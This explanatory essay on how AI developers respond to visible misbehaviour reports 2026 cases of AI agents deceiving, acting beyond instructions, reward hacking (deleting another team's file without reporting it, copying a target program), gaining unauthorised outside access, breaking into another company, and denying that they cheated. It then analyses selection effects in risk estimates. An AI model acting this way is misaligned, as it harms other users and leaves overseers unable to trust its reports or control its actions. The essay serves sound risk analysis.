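On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The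 persistence that made the model useful seems to have been part of the problem, and Jain said OpenAI had to weigh it against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI found misalignment in its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and did not release the model to the public. The July incident probably contributed to this. After that incident, OpenAI promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, by the time that model was released on 3 September, OpenAI's process included an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use. If the new requirements stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the effect of the July incident outlasted the two-week training pause.

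OpenAI was in a good position to wait, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap was under two months. The company also had reasons to look careful, since The Wall Street Journal had already broken the story and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The test results may still have been the real reason for the decision, but OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by abandoning the whole line of models.

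The day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases as a goal. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the schedule would otherwise have been.

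### Cheating models that stay on sale

AI products have often reached or stayed on the market despite visible misbehaviour. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, where an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report this.

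| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

It is too early to know how developers will respond to these figures, but there was already plenty of evidence that leading models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on hacking tasks in July, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most did not admit to cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming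 test. This figure can't be compared with the 4.1% for Anthropic's newer model, because the tests were different.

Cheating of this kind probably causes little alarm because, as with cars, the harm is spread out and the products are useful. Some of it is also only weak evidence that a system seeks power, since an agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a task may have no other aim.

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that had to explain break-ins by their own models over the summer. Embarrassment may have made them more careful, or they may have been better at preventing cheating all along. We can't tell without comparable figures from before July. Meta, which disclosed a similar case, has no model among the seven.

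OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that in one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents learned to probe their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. They sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a high score. So training had encouraged a mild form of the behaviour before the serious form appeared. A developer who tolerates small instances of cheating may be reinforcing the behaviour as well as ignoring a warning.

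### Whether one developer will stop alone

The responses described so far caused delays of weeks or months. A longer pause would let competitors get ahead, and companies have left themselves room to avoid one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. No particular misbehaviour prompted that decision, so it doesn't count as a failure to respond to an incident, but it does suggest that even a company known for caution may not be willing to stop while others continue. OpenAI had already written in its 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

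These companies behaved a little better in August than their policies implied. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. On 14 August the company said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, but it still paused its riskiest reinforcement learning later. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult.

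Leading AI companies also signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but not stopping. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing its role in the attack, with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### Investigations and voluntary commitments

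Governments responded to the July incident mostly by asking questions. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. The newsletter also reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing frontier models. In late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. At the end of September, companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump.

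The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, so the inquiry may have been a response to the break-ins, but it also asked about privacy policies and safeguards in general. The legal question is whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, so the inquiry could lead a company to advertise more carefully without changing its models. If the agency does demand changes to the models, the incidents will have had an effect through a law that long predates worries about AI escaping from tests.

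In June, concern about security led the US government to hold back models from both companies before anyone had disclosed a serious attack by an AI agent. But when agents attacked another company, officials sent subpoenas and sought promises. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, and the June restrictions may have made further ones seem less urgent. Still, a government willing to restrict powerful models may not treat misalignment in the same way.

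### Disasters that changed policy

Research on other hazards covers a longer period. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that alerts the public and officials to a problem at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected policy debates in the US. These events attracted attention, but how much happened next depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake preparation and research, but no equally effective group did the same for hurricanes, even though hurricanes caused a great deal of damage.

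The grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989 had a large effect on policy. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills. Seventeen months after the accident, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised liability limits and required ship owners to phase in double hulls. The accident ended the deadlock, but much of the work on the bill had been done earlier. Advocates of AI regulation are also organised and have proposals ready, so some of the conditions for an AI accident to change policy are in place. But opponents of regulation are well funded and can organise just as quickly.

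Writers on AI risk mention the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island more often than any other precedent. Orders for new US reactors had fallen sharply before the accident, and building continued after it, although people often say the accident ended reactor building in the US. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, while construction had become slower and more expensive. After the accident, utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

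They also cancelled many others, and placed no new orders for roughly three decades. The decline was already under way before the accident, which surely made it worse by hardening local opposition and leading to new safety requirements and delays that raised costs. An analyst who attributes the whole decline to the accident will overestimate how much one frightening event can harm a technology that is still profitable. AI in 2026 is attracting enormous investment, so it resembles nuclear power in the 1960s more than nuclear power in 1978.

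Three Mile Island had a clearer effect on how companies ran their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new operating licences for about a year and tightened its rules on training and control rooms. By the end of 1979 the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and compares their performance. This is the more useful precedent for the running example, because it suggests that a visible failure can produce stronger safeguards that last for decades, even if it isn't enough to stop a technology.

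### Near misses that make people bolder

A warning shot is a kind of near miss, and people don't always become more careful after one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft to participants, including some from NASA. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and clearly higher than the one whose mission failed.

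In a second experiment, participants directed a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive in weather that might disable it. Those who knew the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more likely to drive on. The danger seemed smaller to them, although the earlier drives had not made the rover any stronger.

Tinsley and Dillon, with Matthew Cronin, reported in 2012 that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People took fewer precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more when they thought of the same event as a disaster that had almost happened.

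The decisions at OpenAI before the break-in fit the first interpretation fairly well. Staff had seen agents get around restrictions without much harm, and they let the evaluations continue. The company later encouraged everyone to adopt the second interpretation by calling the July attack a warning shot. The comparison has limits, because participants in an experiment risk nothing and know that they are looking at a hazard, while some of OpenAI's staff seem not to have realised that they were looking at one. Still, the experiments are a reason to doubt that more small incidents would automatically make people more cautious, since people might get used to them.

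Contained incidents may also reassure people because safeguards that catch a misbehaving system every time provide some evidence that they work. But people would be wrong to conclude this when luck or the system's own clumsiness prevented the damage. In July the agents left evidence throughout the shared service and got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. OpenAI can't count on a more capable group of agents to behave the same way.

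### How much caution the record supports

These cases support a modest link from visible misbehaviour to caution. Once the behaviour became public or failed a formal test, the developer usually acted within days and corrected the particular fault. The resulting delays lasted from a few days to perhaps three months. No developer in these cases gave up building more powerful systems, and the strongest lasting changes were to monitoring, testing and security. In the running example, this is a reason to lower the chance that safeguards are too weak around a visibly misaligned system, but only a weak reason to expect a ban.

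The record doesn't give a reliable number for the formula. The four signs that OpenAI noticed between May and July concerned related agents at one company, and the same gaps in monitoring and communication affected several of the decisions, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Counting one of the four responses as adequate would give a rate of 25%, but that rate may not apply to the next incident because OpenAI has since changed its rules.

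A list of known incidents is also a biased sample. Misbehaviour appears on it only if somebody detects it, recognises it and tells the public, and the response often determines whether that happens. If a company pauses training, it has to explain why, and reporters then look into the cause, but it may never have to explain a similar problem that it ignores. This makes responses look more common than they are. Developers presumably also correct many faults during training without announcing them, which biases the list in the other direction.

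The July case involved both silence and disclosure. Outsiders learned of the warnings missed in May and June only because the agents later broke into another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, those warnings would probably not have become public.

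## Correlations produced by selection

Selection effects, such as only some AI incidents becoming public, can make an event look more or less common than it is. They can also create a correlation between two unrelated steps or hide a real one.

### Two causes of one outcome

Suppose misalignment (A) and weak safeguards (B) are independent and each holds in half of 100 cases, so that each of the four combinations occurs in 25. A regulator investigates every case in which at least one of them holds, and an analyst reads only the regulator's files.

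| | B: safeguards too weak | Not B: safeguards strong enough | Total in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: systems misaligned | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Not A: systems not misaligned | 25 | 0 (25 cases not investigated) | 25 |
| Total in the files | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The systems are misaligned in 50 of the 75 files (67%). They are misaligned in 25 of the 50 files with weak safeguards (50%) and in all 25 files with strong safeguards, where nothing else could have prompted the investigation. This pattern comes entirely from the 25 missing cases, though the analyst might conclude from it that developers of misaligned systems tend to build better safeguards.

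In a causal diagram, the arrows from A and B meet at the investigation. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider, and the resulting distortion collider bias. It is also called Berkson's paradox, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in 1946. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, possibly an inflamed gallbladder. Gallbladder inflammation can therefore be more common among hospital patients without diabetes than among the general public, even if diabetes has no effect on the gallbladder. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a simpler example. A patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection.

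*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to condition on a shared cause can bias a result, and so can conditioning on a common effect, known as a collider. Splitting the cases by the difficulty of alignment removed a correlation in the earlier example, but splitting them by whether the regulator investigated creates one here.

Within the files, the correlation is real. An investigator who discovers weak safeguards is right to lower the chance of misalignment from 67% to 50%, because weak safeguards are enough to explain why the regulator opened the case. The analyst's only mistake is to assume that the correlation also holds for cases outside the files.

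Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, note that researchers accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong rates, but often assume that it has little effect on associations. They argue that it can distort associations too. Whether it does so depends on how A and B combine to bring a case into the sample. A convenient measure is the odds ratio, which is the number of cases with both steps times the number with neither, divided by the product of the two mixed numbers. It is 1 if the steps are independent and higher if they tend to occur together. Selection changes it as follows:

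odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in all cases × (s(both) × s(neither)) / (s(only A) × s(only B)),

where each s is the chance that a case of that kind enters the sample. The regulator never investigates cases with neither step, so s(neither) is zero and the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0. But suppose misalignment doubles the chance that a case enters the sample, weak safeguards triple it, and the two together multiply it by six. The fraction is then 1. The sample contains too many misaligned systems and too many weak safeguards, but no false correlation between them.

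In the extreme case, a collection of disasters that each required both steps would be no evidence of how often either occurs alone.

### Stories that hang together

Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so much of what people believe about the later steps comes from imagined scenarios. Writers probably find some combinations of steps easier to use than others. A story in which developers build misaligned systems and also neglect the safeguards has a clear moral. If the safeguards are excellent, the writer has to explain why the developers were so much better at one task than the other, and the ending may be dull.

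Suppose A and B are independent and writers sketch 100 scenarios in proportion to how likely each combination is. They keep 68% of the scenarios where everything goes badly or everything goes well, and 32% of the mixed ones.

| Scenario | Sketched | Share kept | Kept | Share of the stories told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 25 | 68% | 17 | 0.34 |
| Only A | 25 | 32% | 8 | 0.16 |
| Only B | 25 | 32% | 8 | 0.16 |
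| Neither | 25 | 68% | 17 | 0.34 |

The last column matches the running example exactly, but the true joint probability is 0.25. A reader who takes P(B|A) = 0.68 from the stories and applies the chain rule gets 0.34, which is more than a third too high. The chain rule still works, but 0.68 is the conditional probability among the stories told, while the conditional probability in the world is 0.5.

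With six independent steps at 50% each, all six hold in 1 scenario out of 64, or 1.6%. If writers still kept 68% of the all-bad and all-good scenarios and 32% of the rest, the all-bad scenario, where all six steps hold, would make up 3.2% of the scenarios they kept, about double its true probability. The preference for coherent stories would have to be much stronger to produce as large an error as ignoring a shared cause does.

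An analyst can correct for this selection by dividing the share of each kind of story by the rate at which writers kept it. Here 0.34 / 0.68 and 0.16 / 0.32 are both 0.5, so all four combinations are equally likely. In practice nobody knows the rates, because there is little record of discarded scenarios. If writers were four times as likely to keep a coherent story as a mixed one, the same stories would imply a joint probability of about 0.17, compared with 0.34 if they had no preference. An analyst who can't narrow this range should probably use all of it in later calculations.

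### Who makes and judges the arguments

The people who make the estimates are also a selected group. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk, many of them friends and colleagues, were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. In a footnote he said the same of himself, since he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways that are hard to correct, and had tried "hazily" to allow for it in his numbers. A reader who lowers his 5% further for the same reason risks adjusting for it twice.

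The selection can affect the arguments as well as the people. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe silly will usually work on something else, while someone who finds it convincing may spend years improving it. Over time the case for concern will look better developed, even if the two sides began with equally good arguments. A newcomer who can answer every objection they hear may be hearing objections that nobody has worked on much.

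This selection gives outsiders good reason to look harder for objections and to be less impressed by the number of arguments on one side, but it is weak grounds for dismissing any particular argument. Most people who write at length about evolution accept it, for example, and they are right. AI risk also has committed advocates on both sides, so a reader can find the main objections with some effort.

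Selection of people can also change how their answers to different steps are correlated. Imagine four equally common kinds of people, who give 80% or 20% to each of two steps, in every combination. Their average answer to each step is 50%, and the average product of their two answers is 25%. Now suppose that people who give 20% to both steps lose interest in the subject. Among those who remain, the average answer to each step is 60%, and the average product is 32%. Anyone who remains and doubts one step is confident of the other, so the answers are now negatively correlated, and multiplying the two averages gives 36% rather than 32%.

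The correlation among the answers to Bates's survey depends partly on who joins online communities interested in AI risk and who replies to surveys.

Larger surveys have a similar difficulty. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey in 2023, and fewer than 3,000 did. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from the point of view of people worried about existential risk.

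AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses part of this concern. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who left had been the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped one of the extinction questions, the median answers would still have been 5%. So people who gave up partway can hardly have affected the medians. The calculation doesn't cover people who declined before answering anything, as Dietterich apparently did, and there may have been far more of them. But they may have declined because they were busy, in which case their absence would barely bias the results.

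### Systems that pass their tests

Developers select AI systems too, by testing them before release. Suppose half of all candidate systems are misaligned, 60% of the misaligned ones are visibly so, and tests prevent the release of every visibly misaligned system.

| | All candidates | Stopped by tests | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly misaligned | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Misaligned but hidden | 20 | 0 | 20 |
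| Not misaligned | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Of the 70 systems that pass, 20 (29%) are misaligned, all of them hidden cases. Step A in the running example is about deployed systems, so its probability is 29%. An analyst who went back to 50% to correct for the tests would wrongly include systems that were never released.

The tests also change the probability of the next step. In the earlier visibility example, safeguards were too weak in 20% of the visible cases and 80% of the hidden ones, so P(B|A) was 0.44 before testing. Among the systems that pass, it is 0.80. The chance that a released system is misaligned and has weak safeguards is therefore 20/70 (29%) × 0.80, or about 23%. An analyst who took the 29% from released systems but kept the 0.44 from all candidates would wrongly get 13%, because the chain rule requires both probabilities to describe the same systems.

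The share of released systems that are misaligned also depends on what developers do with the 30 systems they stopped. If they replace each one by starting from scratch, with the same odds, until a new system passes, 29% of the systems they release will be misaligned. They might instead keep training each stopped system until it passes. If this removes the misalignment in half of those systems and hides it in the other half, 35 of the 100 released systems will be misaligned. The tests still help, since 50 would be misaligned without them, but the misalignment in all 35 would be hard to detect.

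Carlsmith built a selection condition into his third step, which concerns systems that would seek power but are still "superficially attractive to deploy". A system could meet this condition by pretending to be aligned, or by being extremely useful while its developers overestimated how well they could control it.

Selection for usefulness can create a collider. Suppose usefulness and apparent safety are independent among candidate systems, and developers release any system that is very useful or looks very safe. Among released systems, the very useful ones will look less safe on average than the others, because the others had to look very safe to be released. Customers would see a real pattern among the products on the market, even though usefulness had not made any system less safe.

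### The most optimistic developer

When several developers could each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one effectively decides whether to release it. Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. Bidders in an auction each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

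Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied this to actions that affect everybody and that any one member of a group can take alone. Each member estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N members has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

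1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, and any one of them can release it, the chance that it is released is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

All the members in the model want what is best for everyone, and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

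AI companies also have money at stake, which would presumably raise p. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of each developer's errors come from a test that they all use, and which misleads them all 5% of the time. The chance that at least one developer errs falls from 65% to about 45%, although each still errs 10% of the time. If all their errors were shared, the chance would be 10%. Shared errors lower the risk here because a single mistake is enough, whereas they raise it when several safeguards all have to fail.

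This selection can also affect the safeguards. Suppose two of the ten developers are careless, with a 30% chance each of wrongly releasing an unsafe system, and the other eight have a 5% chance each. The average is still 10%, but the careless two make 60% of the mistaken releases. If safeguards are too weak at 80% of careless developers and 30% of careful ones, they are too weak at 40% of developers overall but in 60% of mistaken releases. An analyst who judges step B by imagining a typical developer will be too optimistic, because a typical developer is less likely than a careless one to release an unsafe system.

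Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. A developer could follow it without consulting the others, by asking how good the release would be if everyone else had judged it harmful. Careful auction bidders do something similar, called bid shading, when they bid less than their own estimate. In the paper's example, where the true values and the errors are equally variable, each of two people should act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. A majority vote would be safer still. If ten independent developers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

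The same arithmetic works against caution when any one member of a group can block a good plan. For example, a beneficial pause in AI development might collapse if any one of ten developers left. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful and leaving, it would collapse 65% of the time.

An obvious objection is that people who ignored their peers have often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone actions may be easier to remember when they turn out well, so selection could have produced the apparent record. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much, in which case the curse would have pushed behaviour closer to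 the right level. Neither reply shows that conformity would have been better overall, nor do they claim that it would. The objection is weaker for irreversible actions, since a group that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind later.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate such risks when they rely on the historical record. "Anthropic" refers to the conditions necessary for observers to exist, and "shadow" refers to the disasters that no observer could find in their own past.

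Their simplest model has a chance P that a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption occurs in some period, and a chance Q that humanity survives it. Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%, and picture 100 planets like ours. Fifty have no eruption. The other fifty do, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with people who can look back, of whom only those on five, or 9%, find an eruption in their past. In general the share is

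PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors see, and the gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. The paper concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. It listed asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares among the hazards affected, because their estimated frequencies rest largely on evidence found on Earth.

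Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument about events that could destroy the planet or more. They argued that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that such events are rare, since any observer would find that their own species had survived.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but rejects the conclusion. The figure describes what survivors will see if the chance of an eruption is 50%. People who don't know the chance have to infer it from what they see, including their own survival. Long survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

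For example, suppose people have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and the chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%. They want to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
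| There was one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The best overall estimate is the observed rate of one in eleven. Someone who looks only at the second row will conclude that history badly understates the danger, but the first row more than offsets this. Thomas says the argument for the shadow neglects the base rate, which here means how probable each hypothesis already is once people take their survival into account.

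If there have been k eruptions, the chance that people survived all of them is Q^k, whatever the value of P. So once people know how many eruptions there were, their survival gives them no further information about how often eruptions happen.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth's history from a planet where eruptions threaten nobody. She could have found that life on Earth had ended, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she estimates the rate of eruptions from their frequency as usual. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. It is hard to see why he should estimate a different rate just because he couldn't have survived to observe a history in which life ended. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses another comparison, a planet where catastrophes never kill everyone but sometimes permanently turn the sky from blue to green.

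Thomas's argument seems stronger, although it depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Under some theories, each person should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers, which can change the odds when a disaster affects how many observers there are. Thomas thinks people shouldn't have to settle that dispute before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way, but acknowledges that others will disagree. The practical difference can be modest. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to avoid the shadow, and estimated that the typical time between cosmic catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years. The direct calculation that Thomas defends gives at least 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

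For AI, the length of the record matters much more than the anthropic shadow. Humanity would have had a 59% chance of getting through five years if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10%, and a 95% chance if it had been 1%. Five safe years therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1. They are also weak evidence about future systems, which will probably be more capable than today's.

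### When to remove a selection effect and when to keep it

How to treat a filter's effect depends on which cases the estimate is about, a group that *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* calls the target population. The analyst should keep the effect if the filter also operates on those cases before the event in question, and remove it if the filter only decided which cases, stories or people came to the analyst's attention.

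Under this rule, a filter's effect can belong in one estimate and have to be removed from another. An estimate of the share of deployed systems that are misaligned should include the effect of pre-release tests, which gives 29%. An estimate of how often current training methods produce misaligned systems should cover every system that developers trained, so a researcher has to add back the 30 that the tests stopped, which gives 50%. Similarly, the tendency of the most optimistic developer to release first belongs in a forecast of what will be released, but not in an estimate of how careful developers are in general.

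Analysts also learn little from an observation they would have made whatever the truth. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would presumably have found ten centenarians even if it were not. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. An auditor who picks ten AI companies because they have had no incidents likewise learns very little from their clean records, and would learn much more by choosing the companies before they released anything.

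Removing a selection effect requires some idea of what the filter left out. An analyst who knows roughly how likely each kind of case was to get through can reweight the cases, as with the stories. Reweighting fails when the filter removed one kind of case completely. The regulator's files contain no cases with aligned systems and strong safeguards, so an analyst would need another source to find out whether there were 25 such cases or 2,500.

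## How to tell a shared cause, a direct link and a selection effect apart

Misalignment and weak safeguards occur together in 34 of the 100 cases in the running example. A shared cause, the difficulty of alignment, can produce that figure, and so can a direct link, in which misaligned systems damage their safeguards. The figure can also appear when the two steps are independent, if whoever compiled the cases was about twice as likely to keep those with both problems or neither as those with only one. All three explanations give the same totals, so no calculation on the totals can show which is correct.

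The analyst therefore needs to know more about the cases. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the chance that safeguards are too weak, first around misaligned systems and then around other systems.

| What the analyst examines | Difficulty of alignment affects both steps | Misaligned systems damage safeguards | Skewed choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 cases | 68% / 32% | 68% / 32% | 68% / 32% |
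| The safeguards in those cases before the systems could affect them | 68% / 32% | 32% / 32% | 68% / 32% |
| Only the cases where alignment is hard | 80% / 80% | 68% / 32% | 68% / 32% |
| All cases, including any the compiler left out | 68% / 32% | 68% / 32% | 50% / 50% |
| All cases where an unrelated event decided whether the systems were misaligned | 50% / 50% | 68% / 32% | 50% / 50% |

These figures assume that only one explanation applies, and that the analyst has plenty of cases and good measurements.

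### Order in time

If an auditor finds that the safeguards were already too weak before the AI system could affect them, the system can't have caused the weakness. If there is a direct link, in which misaligned systems weaken their own safeguards, those safeguards start out no worse than the ones around other systems and become worse later. If the difficulty of alignment is a shared cause of the misalignment and the weak safeguards, the safeguards around misaligned systems are worse from the start.

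When two events happen at the same moment, neither is likely to have caused the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that nearly always erupt together, which suggests a common source.

A shared cause may affect one step sooner than the other, so the order of events doesn't show that the first caused the second. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Economists test for "Granger causality" by checking whether predictions of one quantity from its own history improve when the history of another is added. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) explains that passing this test doesn't show what an intervention would do. A signal that has predicted share prices may stop working once many people trade on it, because their trades change the market. Similarly, odd behaviour by AI systems might reliably come before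 safeguard failures only because a rushed release schedule leads to both.

People also act on what they expect. A developer that fears its next system will be misaligned might strengthen its safeguards months before the system exists. The order of events would then seem to rule out misalignment as a reason for the stronger safeguards, even though the developer added them because it feared misalignment.

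### Holding a suspected cause fixed

An analyst who suspects that the difficulty of alignment is a shared cause can check whether the two steps are still correlated among cases where alignment is equally hard. If they aren't, difficulty screens off one step from the other. The philosopher David Papineau notes that controlling for a factor in this way doesn't require an experiment, only looking at the right conditional probabilities.

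A factor that lies between a cause and its effect can also screen one off from the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way, but unprotected sex is still a cause. Similarly, misaligned systems might weaken safeguards only by corrupting a log that the safeguards rely on. Among cases with a corrupted log, weakened safeguards would then be no more likely with misaligned systems than without them. An analyst might therefore mistake the corrupted log for a shared cause, although a shared cause has to be in place before either step.

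Measuring a shared cause imperfectly can lead an analyst to infer a direct link that doesn't exist. Suppose the difficulty of alignment explains the whole correlation between misalignment and weak safeguards. Experts rate alignment as hard or easy in each case, and are right 80% of the time. Among the cases they rate as hard, the safeguards are too weak for 76% of misaligned systems and 50% of the others. The gap remains because a fifth of those cases are actually easy, and misaligned systems are less likely to be among them.

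### Unselected cases and differences between developers

An analyst can check for a selection effect by choosing the cases before knowing how they will turn out, for example by following every advanced system that companies deploy in a given year. If the original correlation came only from the choice of cases, it will disappear. If it remains, that choice can't explain all of it, but another selection effect may still contribute to it. For instance, the companies that agree to share their records may be unusual.

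Comparing developers helps separate causes that vary between them from causes that don't. Companies that use similar methods at the same time face much the same difficulty in aligning their systems, so that difficulty can't easily explain why one company has misaligned systems and weak safeguards while its rival has neither. The explanation is more likely to be either a cause that differs between the companies, such as carelessness, or a direct link between misalignment and weak safeguards.

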